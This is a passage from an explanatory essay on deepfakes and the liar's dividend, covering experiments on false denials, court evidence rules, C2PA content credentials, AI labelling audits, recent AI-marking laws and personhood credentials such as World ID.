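Habgood-Coote and Harris make a good case that newspapers and other established sources can keep their footage credible. Their answer helps strangers much less. Phone videos have let bystanders contradict a police force or a president without viewers needing to know anything about them. The people who filmed the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis had no reputation with most viewers. If a video is only as credible as its source, witnesses like them can no longer hold powerful people to account unless a newsroom takes up and checks their footage.

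### Testing false denials

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether false denials work. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Participants read about the scandal, except in two experiments where some watched a video instead.

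Some participants then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician, while others read none. One version appealed to general uncertainty, which Williamson summarises in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." The other rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents for a misleading attack.

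The table shows how each response changed support for the politician, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The figures are in standard deviations. Psychologists who study politics usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
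| Blame opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | Not significant | +0.14 |

In February 2021, 44% of participants who read about a politician's scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Either denial cut that share to between 32% and 34%. The denials also raised support among people from the other party. Across the text experiments, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among the politician's own party and 0.17 among the other.

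It's less certain that people believed the denials. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% believed the politician had made the remark when the politician stayed silent, compared with 35% or 36% after a denial. Three earlier tests with vaguer questions found no significant change. Schiff and colleagues suggest that some participants may have admired the politician for standing up to the media rather than believed the denial.

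The denials did not reduce general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. Participants saw only one or two denials, so the experiments can't show how years of denials would affect trust.

Liars' success in calling text evidence fake may have had little to do with AI, since anyone could invent a quotation long before chatbots existed. In an October 2021 experiment, claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than simply saying "I didn't say it", a difference that was not statistically significant. With text, liars may therefore benefit mostly from denying the evidence, as they could before AI. The video results are more relevant to deepfakes, and three of the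 four video tests found no benefit.

Fact-checks seem to help, though the evidence is thin. In the second experiment, from spring 2021, the gain in support disappeared among participants who also read a statement rejecting the politician's claim. But the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove.

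The bigger limitation is that Schiff and colleagues collected their last data in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when convincing AI video was still rare. During the study, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The only denial that worked against video came at the end of that period. Greater awareness may explain its success, but so may the recent midterm elections or the switch to a different survey company to supply participants. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the three researchers say false claims may work better as people hear more about AI images and videos.

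*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a later experiment that found a dividend for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring a speech. They had to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a statement calling the video a deepfake.

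Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for both after an apology. They were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated, by about one point on another seven-point scale. But that suspicion explained only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage. The rest may reflect the harm an apology does by confirming that the politician was drunk. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the lie helping the politicians and how much from the apology hurting them.

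Grohmann and colleagues also suggest why video resisted denial in the American experiments. Participants there were somewhat familiar with half of the clips, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The German participants were mostly seeing their clips for the first time. If familiarity is the explanation, a denial will work best in the first hours after a stranger posts new footage, before anyone has confirmed it.

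Today's video generators should make a false denial more plausible, but neither study used them. According to Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026), Americans overwhelmingly fail to recognise AI-generated political videos. That study did not test false denials, but viewers who can't recognise an AI video can't refute a denial by rewatching the clip. Many already mistake genuine clips for fakes, even when no politician has denied them.

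### Denials outside the laboratory

The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tried the tactic in July 2023 and largely failed. Someone had leaked a recording of him and two others discussing the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders in embarrassing terms. Ardol said on Twitter that his rivals had made it with AI, and pointed out that anyone could get samples of the speakers' voices. Investigations later showed that the recording was authentic.

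Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of Ardol's statement, and only 1.9% accepted it. Many people argued that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, local slang or overlapping voices. Others said they had long known what sort of man he was. People who reply to a politician's post aren't typical of the public, and the most-liked replies are even less typical, so these figures don't measure how many Sudanese believed him.

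The technical argument against Ardol was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker as voice cloning improves. The argument from his reputation should last longer, but it can be used just as well to dismiss true evidence. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief apparently discussing attacks on civilians. In Mohamed's sample of replies, 82.1% rejected the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. The most common reason was distrust of the presenter. Some people accepted the recording as real and defended what the general appeared to say. Those who rejected the post were right, but largely because of which side they were on, and they would probably have rejected a genuine recording too.

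Leaders elsewhere have also disputed real images. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) mentions Trump's false claim in 2024 that photographs of Kamala Harris's large rally crowds were fake. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. Trump told reporters it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already said it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. The same week, Venezuela's communications minister suggested that a US video of a deadly strike on a boat was AI-made. Reuters' initial checks found no sign of manipulation, and later that month Venezuela's interior minister accused the United States of murdering the 11 people on board.

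Other evidence made each of these claims hard to sustain. Thousands of people had attended the rallies, the White House had confirmed the bag, and the US government itself had announced the strike. A lone witness to police violence may have no such evidence. Well-known cases also make the tactic look weaker than it is, because they leave out the false denials that everyone believed.

Doubting a recording can do serious harm even when its authenticity is still disputed. Schiff and colleagues cite Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

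### Do courts need new rules?

Courts have dealt with forgery for centuries, and legal scholars disagree about whether deepfakes require anything new. Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, describes several US proposals:

- Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm would admit a suspected fake only if the side offering it shows that its value as evidence outweighs the risk of unfair prejudice. The ordinary rule favours letting evidence in.
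- Rebecca Delfino would have the judge decide first whether a recording is more likely than not to be authentic.
- John LaMonaca would require other evidence to support a video.

The committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence has been cautious about adding rules for digital evidence. In 2014 it rejected a general rule for authenticating such evidence because it considered the existing rules flexible enough. In November 2024 its members favoured drafting a rule on deepfakes and keeping it in reserve, and they returned to the subject in May 2025. When Cheng's essay appeared in April 2026, the committee was still holding off on a deepfake rule.

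Cheng thinks no new rule is necessary, because jurors can adjust how much they trust each kind of evidence as it becomes easier to forge. People once had good reason to trust a printed letterhead more than a handwritten note, because printing equipment was expensive. Cheap colour printers reversed that. At first, courts treated a photograph as an illustration of what a witness said, and the witness had to confirm that it was accurate. Once surveillance cameras were recording events that nobody had seen, courts had to accept the footage, provided someone could show that the recording process was reliable. If fakes become easy to make and impossible to detect, Cheng expects courts to rely on witnesses again.

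Diamantis and colleagues reach the same conclusion for what they call "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and match genuine recordings in every respect. Spoken lies cost nothing either, and courts handle them by questioning the witness and examining motives and surrounding facts. Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to become better judges of recordings and believe the wider public can too.

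The liar's dividend is another argument against stricter rules. A test that excludes suspected fakes also gives a guilty defendant a reason to cast doubt on a genuine recording. Requiring supporting evidence would most disadvantage a lone bystander, who may have only the video.

But leaving the matter to jurors works only if they adjust by about the right amount, and participants in the experiment with good and bad AI systems did not. Cheng worries more about jurors who start with very different levels of trust. In the earlier table, the same video left the loyal supporter at 31% and the opponent at 97%, so the two could hardly agree on a verdict.

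Social media also lacks the safeguards of a courtroom. A court can make a witness testify under oath, let the other side ask questions for hours, and punish perjury with prison, which makes lying riskier than telling the truth. Without these safeguards, a bystander whose video would convince a jury may still fail to convince people online when it matters.

When only a camera recorded an event, even a court has no witness to question, so it needs evidence of how the recording was made. Cheng suggests that phone makers could provide some of this evidence by embedding cryptographic marks in the pictures their cameras take.

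## Can marks of origin and labels separate honest content from deceptive?

If phones signed every video as they recorded it, a bystander would have evidence to offer when a politician called the footage fake. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Other marks identify AI content, such as the hidden watermarks AI companies put in what their models produce and the "AI-generated" labels social media sites add.

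None of these marks and labels records whether a source is honest, though all are meant to separate honest sources from deceptive ones. Many honest people also have no way to get a mark that would help them.

### Making and checking a content credential

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a fire with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes what happens next.

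1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as when and how it took it. The standard calls these assertions.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and of each assertion. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one pixel produces a different code.
3. It lists the hashes in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using a public certificate, but nobody can produce it without the key.
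4. It stores the assertions, claim and signature in the file as a "manifest". A trusted time-stamp can show when the camera signed it.

If the newspaper crops the picture, the original hash no longer matches, so its editing software makes a new manifest when it exports the file. The software records the crop in the new manifest, keeps the old one as history, and signs the result with a different key. C2PA's guidance also allows the newspaper to remove a detail, such as the photographer's location, but the new manifest has to record the removal.

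A reader's software then verifies the latest manifest's signature and time-stamp, checks whether anyone has revoked the certificate, and compares the assertions with their hashes. It repeats this for earlier manifests and finally checks the picture itself. The reader also needs a reason to trust the signer, because anyone can create a key. C2PA (2025) describes lists of trusted signers and time-stamp services for this purpose.

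A watermark is part of the image itself. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes to an AI image that are too faint to see but that a detector built for the pattern can find. A screenshot loses the credential because it creates a new file, but it often keeps the watermark because it copies the pixels. A watermark can also help a checker find a credential that has been separated from its image.

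| | Valid camera credential | AI watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Whose key signed the file, and which edits the signers recorded | That a particular company's AI made or altered the picture |
| What it leaves open | Whether someone staged the scene, and whether the caption is true | Whether the claim that goes with the picture is true |
| What its absence shows | Very little while few people have credentials | Very little, because many AI tools add none |
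| How it usually disappears | Screenshots and uploads | Heavy editing or deliberate removal |

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that valid credentials can document how a file was made but can't verify that the event happened. A camera pointed at a good screen will sign a picture of whatever it shows. A genuine photograph of a fire in one city keeps its signature when someone posts it as a fire in another. A signature on a restaurant review would show who posted it, but not whether they had eaten there. Credentials can therefore be more useful for eyewitness footage than for most written testimony.

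### When only some honest sources have credentials

In the bridge example, a true report saves a driver 10 minutes and a false one wastes 15, so drivers ignore any report that is less than 60% likely to be true. The example again starts with 90 honest reports and 10 deceptive ones.

Now suppose that half of the honest posters get credentials that liars can't forge, and that these posters' reports are always true. The other 55 reports consist of 45 honest ones and 10 deceptive ones, so only 82% are true. The honest posters without credentials have done nothing differently, but their reports are worth less. Once five in six honest reports have credentials, only 15 of the 25 reports without them (60%) are honest, and at that rate a report without a credential is worth nothing.

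| Honest reports with credentials | Share of the other reports that are true | Value of one of the others, in minutes | Drivers' total gain from all reports, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 7.5 | 750 |
| 45 | 82% | 5.5 | 750 |
| 60 | 75% | 3.8 | 750 |
| 75 | 60% | 0 | 750 |
| 85 | 33% | 0 | 850 |
| 90 | 0% | 0 | 900 |

The last column barely changes. Until 75 reports have credentials, drivers act on every report, so the credentials don't affect their decisions. They only shift credit from honest posters who lack them to honest posters who have them. Drivers gain only after that point, when they start to ignore reports without credentials and so avoid the false ones.

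Credentials help much sooner on a channel that readers have already stopped trusting. If there are 90 deceptive reports instead of 10, drivers ignore all the reports, so each honest one that gains a credential immediately saves 10 minutes. The case for credentials is therefore stronger where readers have stopped believing strangers than where most strangers still tell the truth.

Partial adoption can even leave drivers worse off if honest posters care about being useful. In the earlier version of the example, the number of honest reports was 12 times the value of a report in minutes. If half of those posters get credentials, their reports are worth the full 10 minutes each, so they post 60 instead of 45. The other half starts with 45 reports but now shares its channel with all 10 deceptive ones. This makes its reports less valuable, so some posters stop, which lowers the value further. The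 number of reports from this half falls from 45 to 33, 25, 17, 4 and then 0.

The whole channel could survive 15 deceptive reports before, but with half as many honest posters it can survive only about half that number. Drivers end up with 60 reliable reports worth 600 minutes, instead of a mixed set worth 750. This again depends on how strongly posters react to being less useful.

### Reading silence as bad news

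In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst when a seller could prove quality but doesn't. Suppose four used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and each owner can get a free and honest certificate of the car's value. A buyer would pay $2,500, the average, for a car without one, so the owner of the $4,000 car gets a certificate. The average of the other three is $2,000, so the owner of the $3,000 car gets one too, and the owner of the $2,000 car then does the same. Only the $1,000 car is left without a certificate, so buyers can work out its value.

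The result is the reverse of a lemons market, because sellers reveal their quality from the best down. It requires proof that is free and available to every good seller, and buyers must know that every good seller can get it. Online witnesses are far from meeting these conditions. A video may lack a credential because its maker is lying, because the phone is old, or because an app removed the credential.

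Drivers would lose time if they applied the theory too early. If half of the honest reports had credentials, ignoring the rest would save the 150 minutes that 10 false reports would waste, but lose the 450 minutes that 45 true ones would save. If 85 honest reports had credentials, drivers should ignore the rest, because the 10 false reports would waste 150 minutes and the five true ones would save only 50. The correct response to a missing credential therefore changes as adoption grows, and readers cannot easily tell how widely credentials have been adopted.

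### Who can sign

Professionals got the technology first. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera with C2PA credentials was Leica's M11-P in October 2023. DW reports that the five largest camera makers, Sony, Canon, Nikon, Leica and Fujifilm, have joined the coalition, but that only a handful of models support the standard and owners can't add it to old equipment. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that works with two of its cameras. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, says the cameras are so expensive that their users are probably mostly professionals.

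Strangers most need to give readers a reason to believe them, and they film with whatever phone they have. Google's Pixel 10 phones, on sale since 2025, attach credentials to photographs taken with their built-in camera app. Apple is now engaging with similar efforts, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026). If credentials become standard on new phones, cost will matter less. But people with older phones will be among the last without credentials, when readers have the most reason to ignore anyone who lacks them.

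Some honest sources need to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary maker who uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the C2PA credential in her footage could reveal who she is. She could remove the credential, but her footage would then look like any other unsigned footage, which viewers will trust less as more people sign theirs.

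### What platforms do with the marks

A credential also has to reach the reader. Auditors have tested this for AI content by uploading marked files. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms in 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

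In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test with more AI tools on 21 September 2026. They made 17 pictures and videos with ten tools, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable signs of AI. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

| | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
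| X | 7 of 17 |

Instagram's rise from worst to best may reflect real improvement, but the two tests used different files and the second was small. Some platforms missed content from other companies' AI tools even when it carried standard marks.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the marks had gone. The surviving marks were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read. The test covered only AI content, but the lost marks included C2PA credentials, the kind of record a camera attaches. A bystander's signed video would probably lose its signature too, unless the platform read the credential on arrival and showed the result to viewers. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently added its own mark to downloaded files. It joined C2PA's steering committee the same summer, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands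 AI content labeling* (2026).

Files with intact marks are the easiest to label, but liars have good reason to remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 500 public posts by hand. They found 43 deepfakes among posts about subjects such as war, floods and elections, and only 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's label. The median view count for all the deepfakes they found, including those from searches about AI itself, was 160,000. They counted a post as fake only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. A few posts that they couldn't identify as AI had AI labels.

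### When a mark fails

A fake with a forged credential is more useful to a liar than one without, because readers have been told they can rely on credentials. If 45 honest bridge reports have credentials, drivers will keep acting on every report with a credential until 30 forged reports have them too.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. By 4 September it had confirmed a fault, according to a notice to customers reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. A photographer known as Horshack had found a way to make the camera sign pictures it should have refused to sign. In a later test, a camera signed an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. Nikon suspended the service. It also decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability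 exposed*.

Suspending the service did not stop the problem. It kept new users from installing certificates, but people who already had one could go on signing as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's online service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Some websites that check credentials also went on accepting the pictures. The standard's checking steps include looking for revoked certificates, and the coalition's own software can do this, but a website has to use that function. Revocation also affects everyone who signed honestly, because a certificate can't show which owners cheated.

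Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They found problems in the design itself and concluded that the specifications don't achieve their stated security goals. They call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. If credentials turn out to be easy to forge, they will be no more useful than the stickers on Bai's watermelons.

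### How readers respond to proof of origin

Readers seem to value credentials from news organisations. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each saw previews of six articles, with or without information about where the picture came from. The information made the pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. These results don't show that it helped readers tell true pictures from false ones.

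Showing where a picture came from may increase trust only in pictures that people doubt. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* describes BBC research in which people trusted editorial images less than stock photographs or pictures from the public. Adding provenance raised trust in the editorial images to about the same level, but had little effect on any image that people already trusted more than moderately.

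Readers may trust both the technology and the newspaper behind a known newspaper's signature, but a stranger's signed video has only the technology to support it. It is also uncertain how credentials affect people who don't sign their content. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists how people respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned content among the questions that still need research, and the partial-adoption example depends on that response.

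In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Crediting the photograph or labelling the AI image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many people thought the real photograph was AI-made, and the share who wanted the newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among those who believed they had seen an AI image, even when the photograph was genuine. People who already disliked the outlet may have been readier to think its picture fake, so believing the picture was AI-made may not explain the whole gap.

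### What AI labels do to belief

AI labels make people believe a post less, whether or not it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 social media posts, which paired true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated pictures in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

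| | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | More correct |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer correct |
| False claim, human-made picture | Fewer correct |
| True claim, human-made picture | No significant change |

People took a label on a picture as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. For false claims with AI pictures, labels raised the share of correct answers only slightly, from 82.1% to 84.9%. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though that result was only just statistically significant. Labels on AI pictures also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with real photographs.

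*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found much the same in two larger experiments with 11,044 people. Labels made people less willing to believe and share political posts even when the claims were true. Labelling only some AI images also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Some of that extra trust is justified. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users six real news photographs and six AI images. In the groups that saw labels, three of the AI images had one. Six of the nine unlabelled pictures were therefore real (67%), compared with six of all twelve (50%). A reader who knew this should have trusted unlabelled pictures considerably more.

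People trusted unlabelled pictures only slightly more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, while the rating of labelled ones fell by 0.091. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, though the rise for fakes was not statistically significant. If these effects held, labels would reduce average belief in fakes as long as they reached more than about one fake in nine. Platforms seem to label a larger share than that, even of risky deepfakes. But a good deal of harm could remain even if average belief fell, because the unlabelled third or two-thirds may be the fakes whose makers tried hardest to deceive.

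Other evidence on unlabelled fakes is mixed. *It Works When It Works* found that labels had almost no net effect on how people judged them, because two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labels made people more likely to think an unlabelled AI image was human work, but also more suspicious in general. The labels changed people's beliefs about how an image was made, but not whether they thought it was true.

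The usefulness of labels also depends on who applies them. Suppose that 20 of the 90 honest bridge posters use AI to write or illustrate their reports and label them, while all 10 liars use AI and remove the labels. Every labelled report is then true, compared with 87.5% of the rest, so readers should trust the labelled reports more. But *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. These results suggest that readers would trust the labelled reports less, which gives honest people a reason to hide their use of AI.

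More detailed labels might reduce this penalty by showing what the AI did. LeeYouk built a social media feed in which people could mark the parts of an image that AI had changed and explain why. In a small test, 15 creators found this useful for explaining their work. The 15 viewers also consulted the explanations, but they didn't always trust what an image showed, even when they approved of its explanation. Some people won't read a label at all. Pfefferkorn describes how the US television host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that had a prominent AI label.

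### The law in December 2026

The European Union, California and China all now require marks on AI content, but none requires anyone to prove that honest content is genuine.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. The AI Omnibus law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says it left the transparency duties in force. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues took place before that deadline passed, so platforms may since have received more files with marks to detect.

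Penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. But the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which could include many who post deepfakes on social media. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms are expected to reduce the risks that such content creates. That law lists labels as one way to do this but does not require them. A European Commission press release, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), introduced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying with Article 50 of the AI Act.

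The marking duty also applies to text. Masnick criticises the watermark that Anthropic added to its models' writing in response to the EU rules, because someone who asked for help with English gets the same mark as someone who generated a false story.

California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as Article 50. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), it applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for detecting AI content. The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect standard provenance data in what people post. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add a hidden mark of origin to what they record.

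The 2028 rule comes closest to helping an honest witness, because it would give ordinary phone owners a way to sign their footage. Signing is optional, which protects people who need to stay anonymous but means many honest videos will still have no mark. People with phones made before 2028 won't benefit until they replace them.

China's rules go further. Since September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, Pawelczyk and colleagues report. The rules also penalise people who remove the labels or falsely label human-made content as AI. In *It Works When It Works*, an AI label made people think a machine had produced an image even when a person had, so a wrongdoer could use a false label to discredit genuine footage.

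## Can reputation, identity checks, deposits or AI checking restore belief?

A camera's signature can show where a file came from, but it gives the person holding the camera no reason to be honest. Other remedies are meant to make a source lose more than they gain by lying, by putting their reputation, account or money at risk. These remedies all depend on someone discovering enough of the lies.

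### When a good name is worth keeping

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that a firm will keep a promise no court enforces only if the future income it would lose by cheating is worth more than the one-time gain. Ordinary competition doesn't guarantee this. If the price of a good product only just covers its cost, an honest firm has no future profit to lose, so it does better to cheat. To keep the firm honest, buyers have to pay somewhat more than the cost of good quality. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that this premium also repays sellers for what they spent building a reputation.

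Suppose a local news site earns $1,000 a year more than its costs, and the interest rate is 5%. That income is worth $20,000 today, so the site should refuse any smaller payment for a false story that would certainly ruin it. If readers would discover the lie only one time in 20, a bribe of just over $1,000 is worth taking. An unpaid reviewer has no income to lose, so only conscience or pride would stop them from taking a much smaller bribe.

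Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm they are dealing with, that all of them hear about any cheating, and that a cheat can't return to the industry under a new name. Much online testimony meets none of these conditions. Reputation can still do some good when the conditions hold only partly. In Rogerson (1983), *Reputation and Product Quality*, buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use, yet better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied. But Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. Someone who posts a genuine video of a distant airstrike may never receive that reward.

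### Free names and suspicious welcomes

In the late 1990s, an online support group for parents of premature babies discovered that a member called Kim, who said she was 15, had deceived them for months. Many of the roughly 400 members stopped posting, and the rest agreed to prove to a coordinator that they really were parents, which put some newcomers off. Friedman and Resnick (2001) use this case in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* to introduce the problem of names that people can freely replace.

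In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs. Both gain 1 if they cooperate, but if one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. If players trust newcomers, a cheater can take the gain, drop the name and come back as a newcomer. The remedy is to treat newcomers badly until they have built up a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no other stable arrangement in a large group achieves significantly more cooperation.

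The average loss looks modest, at about 5% of the value of full cooperation if a tenth of the players are replaced by new ones each round, and 11% if a fifth are. But newcomers bear that loss, and someone who films one shooting in a lifetime will be a newcomer when they need to be believed.

AI probably makes an account's history a weaker test of honesty. If a site trusts accounts with a year of harmless posts, a liar can use a chatbot to write those posts for thousands of accounts at once, giving them better records than an honest newcomer has.

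Friedman and Resnick propose a pseudonym that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the new name without seeing it, much as one could sign a paper inside a sealed envelope through carbon paper. This lets members stay anonymous while preventing them from starting again under another name.

### Receipts, vouching and proof of personhood

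A receipt is the identity check most closely tied to what a review says, because it shows that the reviewer at least bought the product. Trustpilot's "verified" mark works this way. Sellers can cheat by buying their own goods, which costs them little more than the site's commission, or $3 on a $20 product at a 15% rate.

Even a check that liars can beat restores some belief, as long as beating it is expensive. In the earlier example, where a believed fake earns $10, readers end up believing 30% of posts if a fake costs $3, but only 0.1% if it costs a cent. But a seller can also bribe genuine buyers, and witnesses to a crime have no receipt to show.

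A stranger without a receipt may know an existing member who will vouch for them. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, review systems that rely on such judgments instead of official documents. Two of them, BrightID and Proof of Humanity, use social connections to establish that each user exists and has only one account, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025). But fake accounts can vouch for more fakes. If every account could vouch for two others, one dishonest member could create over 1,000 fake accounts in nine rounds. The system has to ration vouches or punish people who vouch badly, and either measure makes members less willing to help someone they hardly know.

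*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general tool, similar to Friedman and Resnick's once-only pseudonym. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder uses it to appear under a different pseudonym on each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link those pseudonyms, even if they work together. The scheme relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography.

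A credential of this kind limits how many reports one liar can post. In the bridge example, 60 false reports among 90 honest ones make the channel worthless. If ten liars posted all 60, limiting each to one account and one report leaves ten false reports, and a report is worth 7.5 minutes again. If 60 different people posted them, the credential changes nothing, because each person can still lie once. Porcelli (2026) writes in *Clear Human Web* that a similar proposal limits identities but "says nothing about content", since a machine may have written a page that a person vouches for.

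Limiting how many identities each person can have still matters for corroboration. A personhood credential can show that four different people posted the four videos of a bribe, but it can't rule out that they agreed on a story beforehand.

### Personhood checks in use

The best-known system is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A spherical camera called the Orb photographs a person's iris and converts the image into a code that the person keeps on a phone. In *How to save the internet*, Birchall (2026) explains the advantage over a passkey, the login that a phone unlocks with a face or fingerprint. A passkey shows that someone controls a device, but one person could control thousands of accounts that way. The company says it deletes the photograph, but several European countries restricted the system for a time over privacy concerns.

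By April 2026 about 17.9 million people had signed up, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Tinder was extending a trial from Japan to the United States, DocuSign was testing World ID for signatures, and Zoom planned to use it on video calls. Each company chooses whether to require an iris scan, an official document or just a selfie. The selfie is a doubtful choice, because Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could defeat selfie checks. World's foundation raised another $52 million in July (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). By October it was offering tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

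Most of these uses concern who is on a call or behind a signature. Reddit's case is closer to testimony, because people go there for strangers' opinions and experiences. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, and in March 2026 it announced that it would ask accounts that behave suspiciously to show that a person is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that it was starting with passkeys and Face ID and considering World ID. PPC Land (2026) notes that Reddit chose not to impose a site-wide restriction on AI-written text posted by human accounts, so a person who passes the check can still post a chatbot's invented story. Users also worried that malicious reports could trigger checks on people with unpopular views.

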